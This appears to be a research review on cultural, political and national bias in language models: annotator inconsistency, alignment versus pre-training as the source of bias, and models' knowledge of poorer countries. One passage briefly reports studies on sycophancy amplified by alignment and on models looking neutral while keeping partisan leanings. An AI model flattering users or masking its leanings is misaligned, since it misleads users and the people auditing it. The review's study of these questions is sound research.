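*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) did make such a comparison. Three models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, with versions for users from ten countries. Overall, the advice favoured individual choice more than local survey answers did, especially on women's careers and arranged marriage, but it was more deferential than the surveys predicted on whether to challenge a manager. The general direction supports the critics, but the size of the gap is unreliable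 because other models scored the advice and the benchmark for arranged marriage measured attitudes to divorce rather than arranged marriage itself.

### Whether annotations are preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an annotator's choice often does not reflect an actual preference, although preference tuning assumes that it does. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again. Annotators face a similar situation when a form requires a score.

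Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset designed to capture diverse preferences about chatbots, for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 such pairs, and in 20 percent of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

They then classified 44 inconsistencies in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. In 25 cases they saw no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14 the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One such annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, and only one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These are the researchers' judgements about cases they selected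 for being inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to annotations in general.

The consequences of inconsistent ratings were clearer in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

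The lower ratings have been interpreted as a bias towards permissiveness, but they could more simply be the result of some annotators rating prompts at random. If most of the prompts are plainly harmful, random ratings will pull the average down towards the middle of the scale. For example, if careful annotators average 80 out of 100, someone who rates half the prompts carefully and the other half at random will average about 65 without being any more tolerant of harm.

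Purely random choices cannot explain a lean towards rich countries. Suppose that 73 percent of annotators with a real preference choose answer *a*, but 30 percent of all judgements are coin tosses. The recorded share for *a* falls to 66 percent, and the reward gap shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.67. The coin tosses weaken the majority's influence but don't reverse it, so if anything they make the bias look smaller than it is.

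Errors in the same direction are more dangerous. If the order of the answers on a form splits an otherwise indifferent group 55 to 45, tuning with β at 5 widens that split to 73 to 27. The finished model then has a clear default that comes from the form's layout, and researchers might mistake it for the values of the annotators' country.

The findings therefore make it less certain that a model's values came from its annotators' culture. They do less to weaken the charge of bias itself, because tests of finished models compare the models' answers with public opinion, and those comparisons do not depend on what the annotators meant. The findings also point to a weakness in the training process, since a developer who hires Ghanaian annotators and records many empty answers has learned less about Ghana than the number of annotators suggests.

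Annotators may also understand the question differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Asking each of them twice won't reveal this, because both may answer consistently. If the usual reading varies between countries, a developer could mistake a difference in how people understand the word for a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure it.

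Removing inconsistent annotators could create a new skew if, for example, people working in a second language contradict themselves more often. In PluriHarms, demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, though a sample of 100 people could miss small effects. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

### When Western opinion matches human rights

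Even when it is measured well, a lean towards Western opinion may not always be a fault. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 66 countries. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model chose "never justified", as did 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A developer who wanted the model to match Tajik opinion would have to make it less firmly opposed to domestic violence.

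To see whether this was part of a pattern, Zhou and colleagues had three models judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. They counted an answer as a violation if at least two models classified it as one. These results matched the researchers' own judgments on 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers. The table's second column shows how strongly being a Western country was associated with closeness to a model's answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other columns give the percentage of answers that violated each charter.

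| Model | Link with Western countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to produce outputs that violate human rights. That holds under the Universal Declaration when they are compared with GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, which the researchers call the most WEIRD model, did no better than Qwen under that declaration and had the most violations of all under the ASEAN one. Across the five models, the correlation between how WEIRD a model is and its violations is −0.59 under the Universal Declaration and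 +0.58 under the ASEAN declaration, but five models are too few for either figure to mean much.

GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, even though its link with Western countries was almost as strong as GPT-3.5's. This suggests something else mattered more, perhaps its later training. GPT-3.5 also gave some of the sexist answers, agreeing that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is. The count also includes answers that violate nobody's rights. The judges recorded a violation when GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, although the question asked what happens, not what should happen.

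The totals therefore do not show that making a model less Western makes it less respectful of rights. The domestic violence example is a better argument because it doesn't depend on the totals. It shows that the majority view on some questions endangers people, so matching national opinion cannot be the only aim.

Varshney's charge of moral absolutism against the Universal Declaration applies here too. When the United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948, most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The regional charters partly answer this objection, because governments in those regions wrote them. Zhou and colleagues find that the charters share a commitment to dignity, equality and basic rights, but also differ. The African Charter gives more weight to the rights of groups, for example, and the ASEAN declaration to state sovereignty. The overlap supports a ban on wife-beating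 much better than it supports the other views that models share with New Zealanders. Governments also sign charters that many of their citizens may disagree with, so a charter doesn't prove what people in a region believe.

Many of the disputed questions are not about rights. The World Values Survey, for example, has 49 questions on trust and membership of organisations. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how much confidence it had in institutions such as the police, its answer was "quite a lot". Sixty percent of Germans chose that answer, compared with 31 percent of Libyans. Another 48 percent of Libyans had little or no confidence. They may be describing their own institutions accurately, which does not make them less respectful of human rights.

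### Disagreement and harm

A model disagrees with a country when its answers differ from the usual answers there. It harms people in that country if anyone acts on its answers and those people end up worse off as a result. Surveys can measure disagreement but not harm, and either can occur without the other.

A Tajik woman who asks whether her husband may beat her is better off being told no, although only 23 percent of Tajik respondents chose that answer. She may be one of them, since a national average hides the people who disagree with it. By contrast, GPT-3.5 answered "not at all" when asked how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives. Of the Kenyans surveyed, 37 percent said that such interference happens and 23 percent said that it does not. A Kenyan who relied on the model's answer could misjudge a real danger, even if the model and the user had the same values.

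Advice is harder to classify. In one dilemma from the study by Jeripity Venkata, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents who need support. Encouraging the child to go may be reasonable where the parents have pensions and public care, but disastrous where they have neither. The harm would come from a wrong assumption about the parents' circumstances, which a model could avoid by asking. In another dilemma, a newly married woman says she wants to keep her career, but her husband wants her to give it up. Advice that supports her may contradict local opinion without harming her, though it could harm her if it ignored what might happen when she refuses.

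Matching a country's opinions doesn't guarantee that a model will treat its people well either. The model could match them perfectly and still get the country's laws wrong. Changing a model's survey answers may not even change its behaviour outside the survey. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that moving a model closer to a country on the map of values does not necessarily make its longer answers or its advice more appropriate.

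Some critics would count a model's disagreement with a society as a harm if a few foreign companies gradually changed what that society believes. Even if each answer is defensible, millions of similar answers could make opinions more uniform. To test this, researchers would have to follow users over time and see whether their views moved towards the model's. They would also have to decide which changes count as damage, since some, such as a fall in support for wife-beating, would be improvements.

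Researchers could improve the surveys by sorting the questions before measuring how far a model's answers are from a country's opinion. Zhou and colleagues propose a smaller set of questions for testing respect for human rights. Researchers need to compare answers about local conditions, such as how the police behave, with the facts in each country. The remaining questions cover topics such as national pride, the importance of God and how much children should obey their parents. For these, distance from a country's opinion is the best evidence that a model favours one culture over another.

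## Does the bias enter in pre-training or in alignment?

Three studies seem to give contradictory evidence on whether alignment adds to the bias. In the earliest, alignment moved models towards American opinion. In another, on reward models, values from the base model persisted through training on tens of thousands of preference judgements. In the latest, most base models hardly favoured any country until their developers aligned them.

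### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested nine models of about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two were base models (Llama 2 and Mistral 7B), three had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and four were finished chatbots. All nine are small and old by today's standards, but comparing them made it possible to see what each stage had changed.

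One test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player hinted at a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the model had to name the secret word. Both base models did badly in every dialect. Llama got about 5 percent right and Mistral about 8 percent. OpenChat, which was made from Mistral by supervised fine-tuning, scored 36 percentage points higher than Mistral on American English, 28 higher on Nigerian and 20 higher on Indian. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning had much less effect.

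The models improved for everyone, but most for Americans. It is less clear that alignment created the gap. A base model that gets 8 percent right can barely play the game, so it could not show a large gap even if it already processed American English better.

The models mostly improved in other languages too, although their developers were aiming at English. On multiple-choice reading questions in nine languages, most scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. On questions that required picking an answer out of a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got worse in six of the nine. The likely reason is that about 13 percent of Tülu's fine-tuning examples were in languages other than English, which its developers had not intended, whereas Zephyr's were 99.9 percent English.

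Bengali scores on the passage task fell after alignment in all four chatbots, by 0.8 to 12.7 percent. Tülu's 1.3 million fine-tuning examples included 71 in Bengali, and Zephyr's included none. This is a fairly clear case of alignment making a model worse for people in a poorer country, and it didn't require anyone to prefer English answers to Bengali ones.

To study opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how much closer each model was to American opinion than to opinion in the other countries. For Llama 2, alignment widened this gap from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The model was 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States before alignment, and 3.5 points closer to the United States afterwards. The gaps for Germany, Australia and Brazil changed little.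 These shifts are small, but the other models shifted in similar ways, and all of them went from being closer to Nigeria to being closer to the United States.

### A reward model's favourite countries

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as answers to each. For the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of American adults, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the respondents' ranking. The model ranked only Morocco above the United States. GPT-4, rather than human annotators, provided the judgements used to train the reward model.

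Yet Starling did not adopt the ranking. When the researchers ranked countries by the probability each model assigned to the same statements, Starling's order closely matched that of its base model, Mistral, and had little in common with its reward model's. They suggest that preference tuning did not include questions like these, so the reward model's preferences on them had no effect.

Another possible explanation is word frequency. The probability of a sentence such as "Slovenia has the best flag" depends partly on how often "Slovenia" appears in the training text. Models with the same base would therefore rank countries similarly, whatever preferences they learned later.

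### Values that survive preference training

Starling's answers did not follow its reward model's preferences, and a reward model's scores may not fully follow the preference data it was trained on. Christian and colleagues, whose "Love" and "Freedom" example came up earlier, tested ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used 54 differently worded prompts asking for the greatest or the worst thing ever, and compared each model's scores for two groups of words from a psychologists' dictionary. "Agency" words, such as success and skills, concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as friends and relationships, concern ties to other people.

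The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to what is the greatest thing ever, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, including the versions that had only been pre-trained.

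Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the two models roughly converged only at about 100,000. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the others with that many comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

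This evidence bears only indirectly on inequalities between countries. Gemma and Llama are both American, so their makers' nationality cannot explain why they differ, and a preference for the word "freedom" does not amount to a position on relations between countries. The researchers also started their training from models that Google and Meta had already aligned. The experiments do show that a dataset of ordinary size may not overwrite what a reward model started with.

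This complicates any comparison of a model before and after tuning. Suppose a base model favours one of two answers by 0.5 in log-odds, so it gives that answer 62 percent of the time, and annotators are evenly split. If the reward model comes from the same base and keeps the 0.5 lean despite the annotators, tuning with β at 3 adds another 1.5, and the finished model gives the answer 88 percent of the time. Alignment produced this increase by amplifying a preference that came from pre-training.

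### Choosing between two countries

Bladon and Bent (2026) attribute the bias to alignment in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, the study that deals most directly with international politics. They compared the base and aligned versions of seven models from seven companies, using 79 short scenarios they wrote about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second country shoots it down. The model must answer A or B when asked which country acted more justifiably, and again when asked which acted less justifiably.

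Each country played both roles, and the researchers swapped the order of the names to cancel out any tendency to choose option A. They then discarded scenarios in which models tended to name the same country for both questions, since a real preference should produce opposite answers. This left 31 scenarios, and a looser filter would have kept 75 without changing the direction of the results.

The score is the log-odds of choosing China over its opponent, averaged over scenarios and opponents. In English, six of the seven base models scored between −0.73 and −0.15, so they were mildly unfavourable to China or close to neutral. Qwen 2.5 rose from −0.15 before alignment to +2.91 after it, equivalent to choosing China 95 percent of the time instead of 46 percent.

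Nothing similar happened to the other Chinese models. Baichuan moved from −0.25 to +0.17, which is not clearly different from zero, and Yi moved against China, from −0.47 to −0.72. GLM rose from −1.47 to −0.10, but its base model had much stronger positive and negative biases than the other base models, and alignment weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's developer, Zhipu AI, had already trained this "base" model on instruction data. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

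The direction of the shift matched the maker's region in six cases out of seven. If each direction were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5 percent of the time (p = 0.125), so the count alone is weak evidence. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. Without GLM, the count is five out of six, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time.

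"Matching the maker's region" also overstates the pattern. For Western models, it means only that they shifted against China. Mistral's aligned model is French-made, but it scored −1.46 on favouring France when Bladon and Bent asked in English. It favoured France only when asked in French, scoring +0.45.

The study's title overstates its result. Post-training also uses data, so a bias that enters at this stage may still come from data. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which part of post-training causes the bias or whether anyone intended it. The rules on political content give Chinese developers a motive, but the scenarios didn't cover Taiwan, Xinjiang and the other subjects where those rules matter most.

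A large shift also does not prove that the training was very one-sided. If preference tuning alone moved Qwen by 3.06, the judges must have chosen the answer favouring China about 96 times in 100 with β at 1, but only 65 times in 100 with β at 5.

### Installed or made measurable

A more serious problem is that alignment changes how well the test measures bias. Suppose a base model has a true bias of 1.0 towards one country, but handles multiple-choice questions so badly that only a tenth of that bias appears in its answers. If alignment teaches it to answer the questions properly, its measured bias rises from 0.1 to 1.0 even though its true bias has not changed. Bladon and Bent say they cannot rule this out.

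The problem is obvious for Mistral, whose base version gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04 percent, so its score covers a tiny fraction of what the model might have written. Qwen's base version gave them 99.8 percent, and the researchers take this as a sign that its neutral score is genuine. But a model that favored one letter regardless of which country it stood for would also score close to zero once the order of the countries had been swapped.

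The aligned models' scores also depend on the method. Bladon and Bent reran these models, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the letter.

| Aligned model | Developer | Score, letter only | Score after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI, China | −0.10 | −2.47 |
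| Llama 3 | Meta, US | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | −2.77 | −3.27 |

After giving reasons, GLM was more biased against China than Llama. Qwen's probabilities still favoured China, but its written answers favoured China and the other country almost equally often, because it tended to choose whichever country was labelled B and then justify the choice. Someone reading those answers would have noticed little bias. The base models were not tested this way, so these results can't show what alignment changed.

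Two other studies suggest that a model's outward behaviour is a poor guide to the biases it contains. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines biases triggered by a hint in the prompt, such as agreeing with the user. Four of the five base models in the study followed such hints only 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their aligned versions did. Their internal activity nevertheless held a weak trace of the bias, which alignment made three to five times stronger. Neutral behaviour after alignment can also be misleading. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that alignment had made the model outwardly neutral but left its partisan structure intact.

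Differences between languages give some evidence that pre-training contributes to the bias. When Bladon and Bent asked in Chinese instead of English, all seven base models became more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81. If the direction of each shift were random, all seven would move the same way only about once in 64 tries. The models probably share some training text, so they are not fully independent, but the result fits the earlier finding that Chinese state media in pre-training text can make a model's answers more favourable to the government. Qwen's base model shifted by only 0.13 and was close to neutral in Chinese as well, which makes it harder to argue that Chinese pre-training text alone explains the aligned model's score.

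### Tests that a base model can take

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, which works as well on base models as on chatbots because it doesn't require them to answer questions. It compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The study covered more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

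In OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish copies saved during training, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7 percent of pre-training, as the model was learning basic language skills. Stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training text also tended to be stronger in the model. The overall strength of the preference stayed about the same through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. In three model families, Yahia and colleagues copied pieces of internal activity between the base and aligned versions. The pieces worked almost as well in the version they were copied into, which suggests that alignment had left the mechanism behind the bias in place.

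Political opinions changed more. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested a newer model, OLMo 3, at three stages of training. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites on subjects such as welfare, migration and the environment. The model leaned the same way at every stage, but less consistently before alignment. They also had other models classify samples of the training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training data and by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data.

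This is close to what the claim about countries requires, which is that pre-training sets the direction of the skew and alignment adds to it. However, the comparison covers only eight policy areas and one family of models, and a base model's opinions could again appear weaker partly because it answers questions badly.

The OLMo result does not show that Qwen's preference also dates from pre-training, because Alibaba's alignment data may contain a great deal that favours one country over another. OLMo's may contain very little, in which case alignment would not be expected to change the model's views of countries.

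### Writing answers and ranking them

"Alignment" also covers two kinds of training that affect values differently. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 11 topics during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. Training one small Llama model on real conversations with GPT-3.5 raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on machine-written instructions hardly changed that share but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

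Preference tuning on two popular datasets then changed little. The preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position and differed in length or tone, so the reward gap between positions was close to zero. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned that way. Classic reinforcement learning still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises the model for drifting from its starting point.

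These results could explain why Durmus and colleagues saw no strong effect from extra human feedback, while Ryan and colleagues found that aligned models had moved towards American opinion. Supervised fine-tuning may have caused most of that shift. If so, the people and models that write example answers influence a model's values more than the annotators who choose between answers, and much of the debate about annotators' nationality concerns the less influential group.

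Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar difference when they tried to remove a preference. They first trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to side with Democrats or Republicans to varying degrees. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on evenly mixed answers brought every copy back to about neutral. Direct preference optimisation on the same mix left each copy close to where it had started, as the formula for preference tuning predicts when judges are evenly split. With this method, strongly partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

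### Does alignment change only what its prompts cover?

Ryan and colleagues' explanation for Starling could also reconcile the three main studies. Perhaps alignment changes a model's answers only to the kinds of prompts it includes, and other answers stay as they were in the base model. Starling's training may have included no questions about flags, which would explain why its answers about countries stayed like Mistral's. Alibaba's training presumably did include international politics, so Qwen's answers on that subject changed.

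Liu and colleagues tested something similar using American survey questions on which two groups usually disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with different levels of education. They trained three base models on mixtures in which one group supplied anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the answers, and kept some questions out of the training. On questions that the training covered, a majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. On the other questions, the answers also moved towards the majority group, but by less, and they changed little once that group supplied more than about 70 percent of the data.

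So the strict version of the idea is wrong, at least for American groups. But the untrained questions concerned the same social divides as the trained ones, and a model trained to sound like a Republican on guns can presumably also give Republican answers on taxes. Training on less closely related subjects can also change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports such a change in models trained to support particular teams, though not in a clear partisan direction. The training may simply have taught them to state opinions instead of responding that they have none.

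Qwen's own results also count against the strict version. Its preference for China was as strong in scenarios about borders, trade and airspace (+3.09) as in those about sovereignty, nuclear programmes and other highly political subjects (+3.10). When Bladon and Bent invented country names, Qwen ranked the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. Alibaba can't have trained Qwen on invented countries, so if alignment did install the preference, the model generalised it well beyond any particular prompt.

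The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which alignment has the most effect on the subjects it covers but also affects related ones. Starling is then hard to explain, because at least some of its reward model's ranking of countries should have spread too. The penalty for drifting could have prevented this, or ranking countries by the probability of a sentence may have been too crude to detect the change.

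It may be impossible to tell by reading training data what a model will learn from it. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political leanings answer school mathematics problems and other questions that did not ask for opinions, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' leanings. A model trained on a foreign model's answers may therefore pick up that model's preferences even if every mention of politics has been removed from the answers.

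The same practice makes it harder to separate pre-training from alignment. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* points out that Alibaba used aligned versions of an earlier Qwen to filter the pre-training text of Qwen 2.5 and to write some of it. The "base" version of Qwen 2.5 had therefore already learned from aligned models. If those models favoured China, one would expect the new base to do so as well, which makes its neutral score more surprising.

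### An experiment that could decide

Bladon and Bent say that the next step is to repeat their test on a model with published checkpoints from every stage, such as OLMo. Checkpoints would show when the score changes. They would not by themselves separate a bias that alignment installs from one that it makes measurable, so the experiment needs several parts:

1. **Use a test that works at every stage.** Researchers could end each scenario with a sentence saying that one country was in the right, and compare its probability with that of the same sentence about the other country. They would have to subtract the effect of some countries' names simply being more common.
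2. **Teach the base model only how to answer.** A short round of fine-tuning on questions such as which of two numbers is larger would teach it to reply with A or B without telling it anything about countries. Because even training on sports teams can change political answers, researchers should repeat this with several unrelated sets of questions.
3. **Swap the alignment data.** They would take one Chinese and one American base model and align each of them twice, once with each country's data.
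4. **Remove countries from the alignment data.** A copy of each model trained without any material on international affairs would show how far preferences spread from other subjects.
5. **Save a copy after supervised fine-tuning** and another after preference tuning, to find out which of them is responsible.

The second part is the most informative. If the score of Qwen's base model rose from −0.15 to about +2.91 after it learned only to answer with a letter, the preference must have been there since pre-training. If the score stayed near zero, alignment almost certainly introduced the preference. A score of about +1.5 would mean that pre-training and alignment each accounted for about half of it.

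*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used the same swap earlier to study 32 cognitive biases, which are errors in reasoning that psychologists have documented in people. It trained each of two base models on the other's instruction data and examined whether the resulting biases grouped by base model or by data. According to Yahia and colleagues, pre-training was the main cause. For bias between countries, both models trained on the Chinese data should favour China if alignment is the main cause, whereas both versions of the Chinese base model should favour it if pre-training is.

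Researchers should also include smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched a large collection of web text for state media articles and found that these make up as much as 17.8 percent of the text in Uyghur. A base model that is neutral in English could be far from neutral in a language where one government publishes so much of the available text.

The main obstacle is that the swap would reveal what happened to Qwen only if Alibaba released its alignment data. With substitute data, the experiment could only show what kind of training can produce such a preference. Researchers could do the second part without Alibaba's help, because both versions of Qwen 2.5 are free to download, and Bladon and Bent ran all their models on a single consumer graphics card.

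## Do models know less about poorer countries?

A model that has learned little about a country can disadvantage it, even if the model doesn't favor another country. Hung bases the conclusion that training and alignment reinforce inequality between countries on how often a model could answer questions about each country.

### Eight questions about each country

During a two-day hackathon, Hung asked Llama-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, 1,704 questions about the 2025 values of eight indicators in each of 213 countries and territories. The indicators included private investment in AI, AI patents, the size of the AI workforce and the speed of the fastest AI computers.

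Only 11.4 percent of the answers, about 194, gave a figure. Hung classed these as "factual" without checking any of them. In another 44 percent, the model replied that it had no data, and most of the remaining answers described a country's AI industry in general terms. Of the 30 places with the highest refusal rates, ten were in sub-Saharan Africa and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Hung's conclusion does not follow from these results. A model released in 2024 cannot have learned statistics for 2025, so it should have declined to answer about every country. Any figure it gave was a guess or an older number. The model often declined to answer about Chad but often gave figures for Austria, so its responses about Chad were correct more often.

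The rankings also don't match countries' wealth well. The 20 places for which the model gave the most figures included Laos, Angola, Madagascar and the tiny Caribbean territory of Anguilla, but not the United States, China, Germany or Japan. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus and Latvia were among the 30 with the most refusals. Angola was on both lists, which can happen when the model is asked only eight questions about each country and a few answers decide the country's rank.

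Hung did not compare a base model with its aligned version, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of alignment. Badhe and colleagues say post-training can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or decline to answer them, because wrong answers reduce its reward. If that happened here, alignment made Llama more cautious about little-documented countries without removing any knowledge of them. The audit also has no data on trade, investment or political power, so it cannot show that models made countries less equal.

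### A larger study with the opposite result

Hung acknowledged that the figures were unchecked and the year was too recent, and corrected both problems in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026). This study used 2,990 recorded values for 18 indicators from 2010 to 2023. Hung asked four models about each value in three different wordings, which produced 35,880 answers, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 percent of the recorded value.

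Only 27.4 percent of the responses were correct. The models declined to answer less than once in a thousand, so nearly all the other responses were wrong figures. Users therefore get no warning about which figures to distrust.

The models did best on Africa, with 35.1 percent correct, followed by the Americas (30.2), Asia (28.1), Europe (24.4) and Oceania (23.5). All four models did better on the Global South than on the Global North.

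| Model | Developer's country | Correct, Global North | Correct, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 25.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 11.0% | 15.9% |

The developer's country made little difference. The South's advantage was 12 points for the Chinese models and 10 for the Western ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

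### Small numbers and easy guesses

Hung had expected the opposite result and suggests that the 10 percent margin favours countries with small numbers. But Hung's example compares errors of different relative sizes. A model passes if it answers 40 when a poor country published 44 AI papers, an error of 9 percent, and fails if it answers 12,000 when the United States published 15,000, an error of 20 percent. An answer of 13,650 for the United States would also be off by 9 percent, and it would pass.

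A proportional margin is no looser for small values. Suppose a model picks a whole number at random from zero to twice the true value. Its chance of passing is 10 percent whether the true value is 15,000 or 44. The chance falls to 5 percent for a true value of 9, because only an exact answer passes, then rises to 14 percent for 3 and 33 percent for 1, because there are few numbers to choose from. A true value of zero is easier still, even though only an exact zero passes, because zero is the obvious guess for a country with hardly any AI industry.

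Regulation had the highest accuracy of any theme, at 42.2 percent. One of its indicators counts the AI-related bills that each of 124 countries enacted into law. Few countries pass such a law in any given year, so most of the values are probably zero, and a model that always answered zero would usually be right on this indicator.

Hung's other explanation is that the dataset covers countries unevenly. Two indicators, the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the size of those models, have figures almost exclusively for rich countries, and the tested models almost never got them right (1.8 percent correct). But these indicators supply only 114 of the 2,990 values, and leaving them out raises overall accuracy only from 27.4 to 28.4 percent, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 11 points between Africa and Europe.

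Coverage matters more for the indicators other than those two. A rich European country could have as many as 48 values for them, including ten on security breaches at its businesses. A poor African country might have 12: four for AI publications, four for citations of those publications, two for business skills, one for AI bills, and one for digital government. Suppose a model always answers the question about bills correctly and gets a quarter of the other questions right, for both countries. Its accuracy is then 31 percent for the African country and 27 percent for the European one, although it is equally accurate on each indicator in both.

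Yes-or-no questions can explain very little because there is only one, about whether a country had published a national AI strategy. It covers 35 countries in two years, so it provides at most 70 values.

Uneven coverage cannot be the whole explanation either. When Hung adjusted for the model, the year and the theme of the question, the odds of a wrong figure were still only about half as high for Africa as for Europe. Unless the models do know Africa better, the remaining difference must arise because answers within a theme are easier to guess for some countries than for others. Counts of AI patents and publications are probably easier to guess for the many African countries that have very few of either. Accuracy was also highest for 2010 (30.7 percent), when such counts were lowest, though the questions for that year left out the harder business statistics.

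Easy guesses therefore explain the reversal better than a loose margin does. Researchers could check this by scoring a rule that always gives the most common value for each indicator in each region. If the rule also scored higher for Africa than for Europe, the models' higher scores for Africa would not be evidence of knowledge.

### The same statistics for every country

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) largely avoided the problem of uneven coverage by asking 20 models, all from 2023, for the same 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries, including population, unemployment and maternal mortality. It measured error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an exact answer.

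The models' average error rose steadily as income fell, from 0.35 for high-income countries to 0.48 for low-income ones. It was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. All 20 models were less accurate on some regions than others, and 18 did worst on low-income countries. The models tended to be more accurate on countries with higher output per worker (a correlation of −0.40 with error), but were not clearly better on those with more people or larger economies.

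This measure is hard on small values. It divides the difference between the two numbers by the larger one:

error = |answer − true value| ÷ max(answer, true value)

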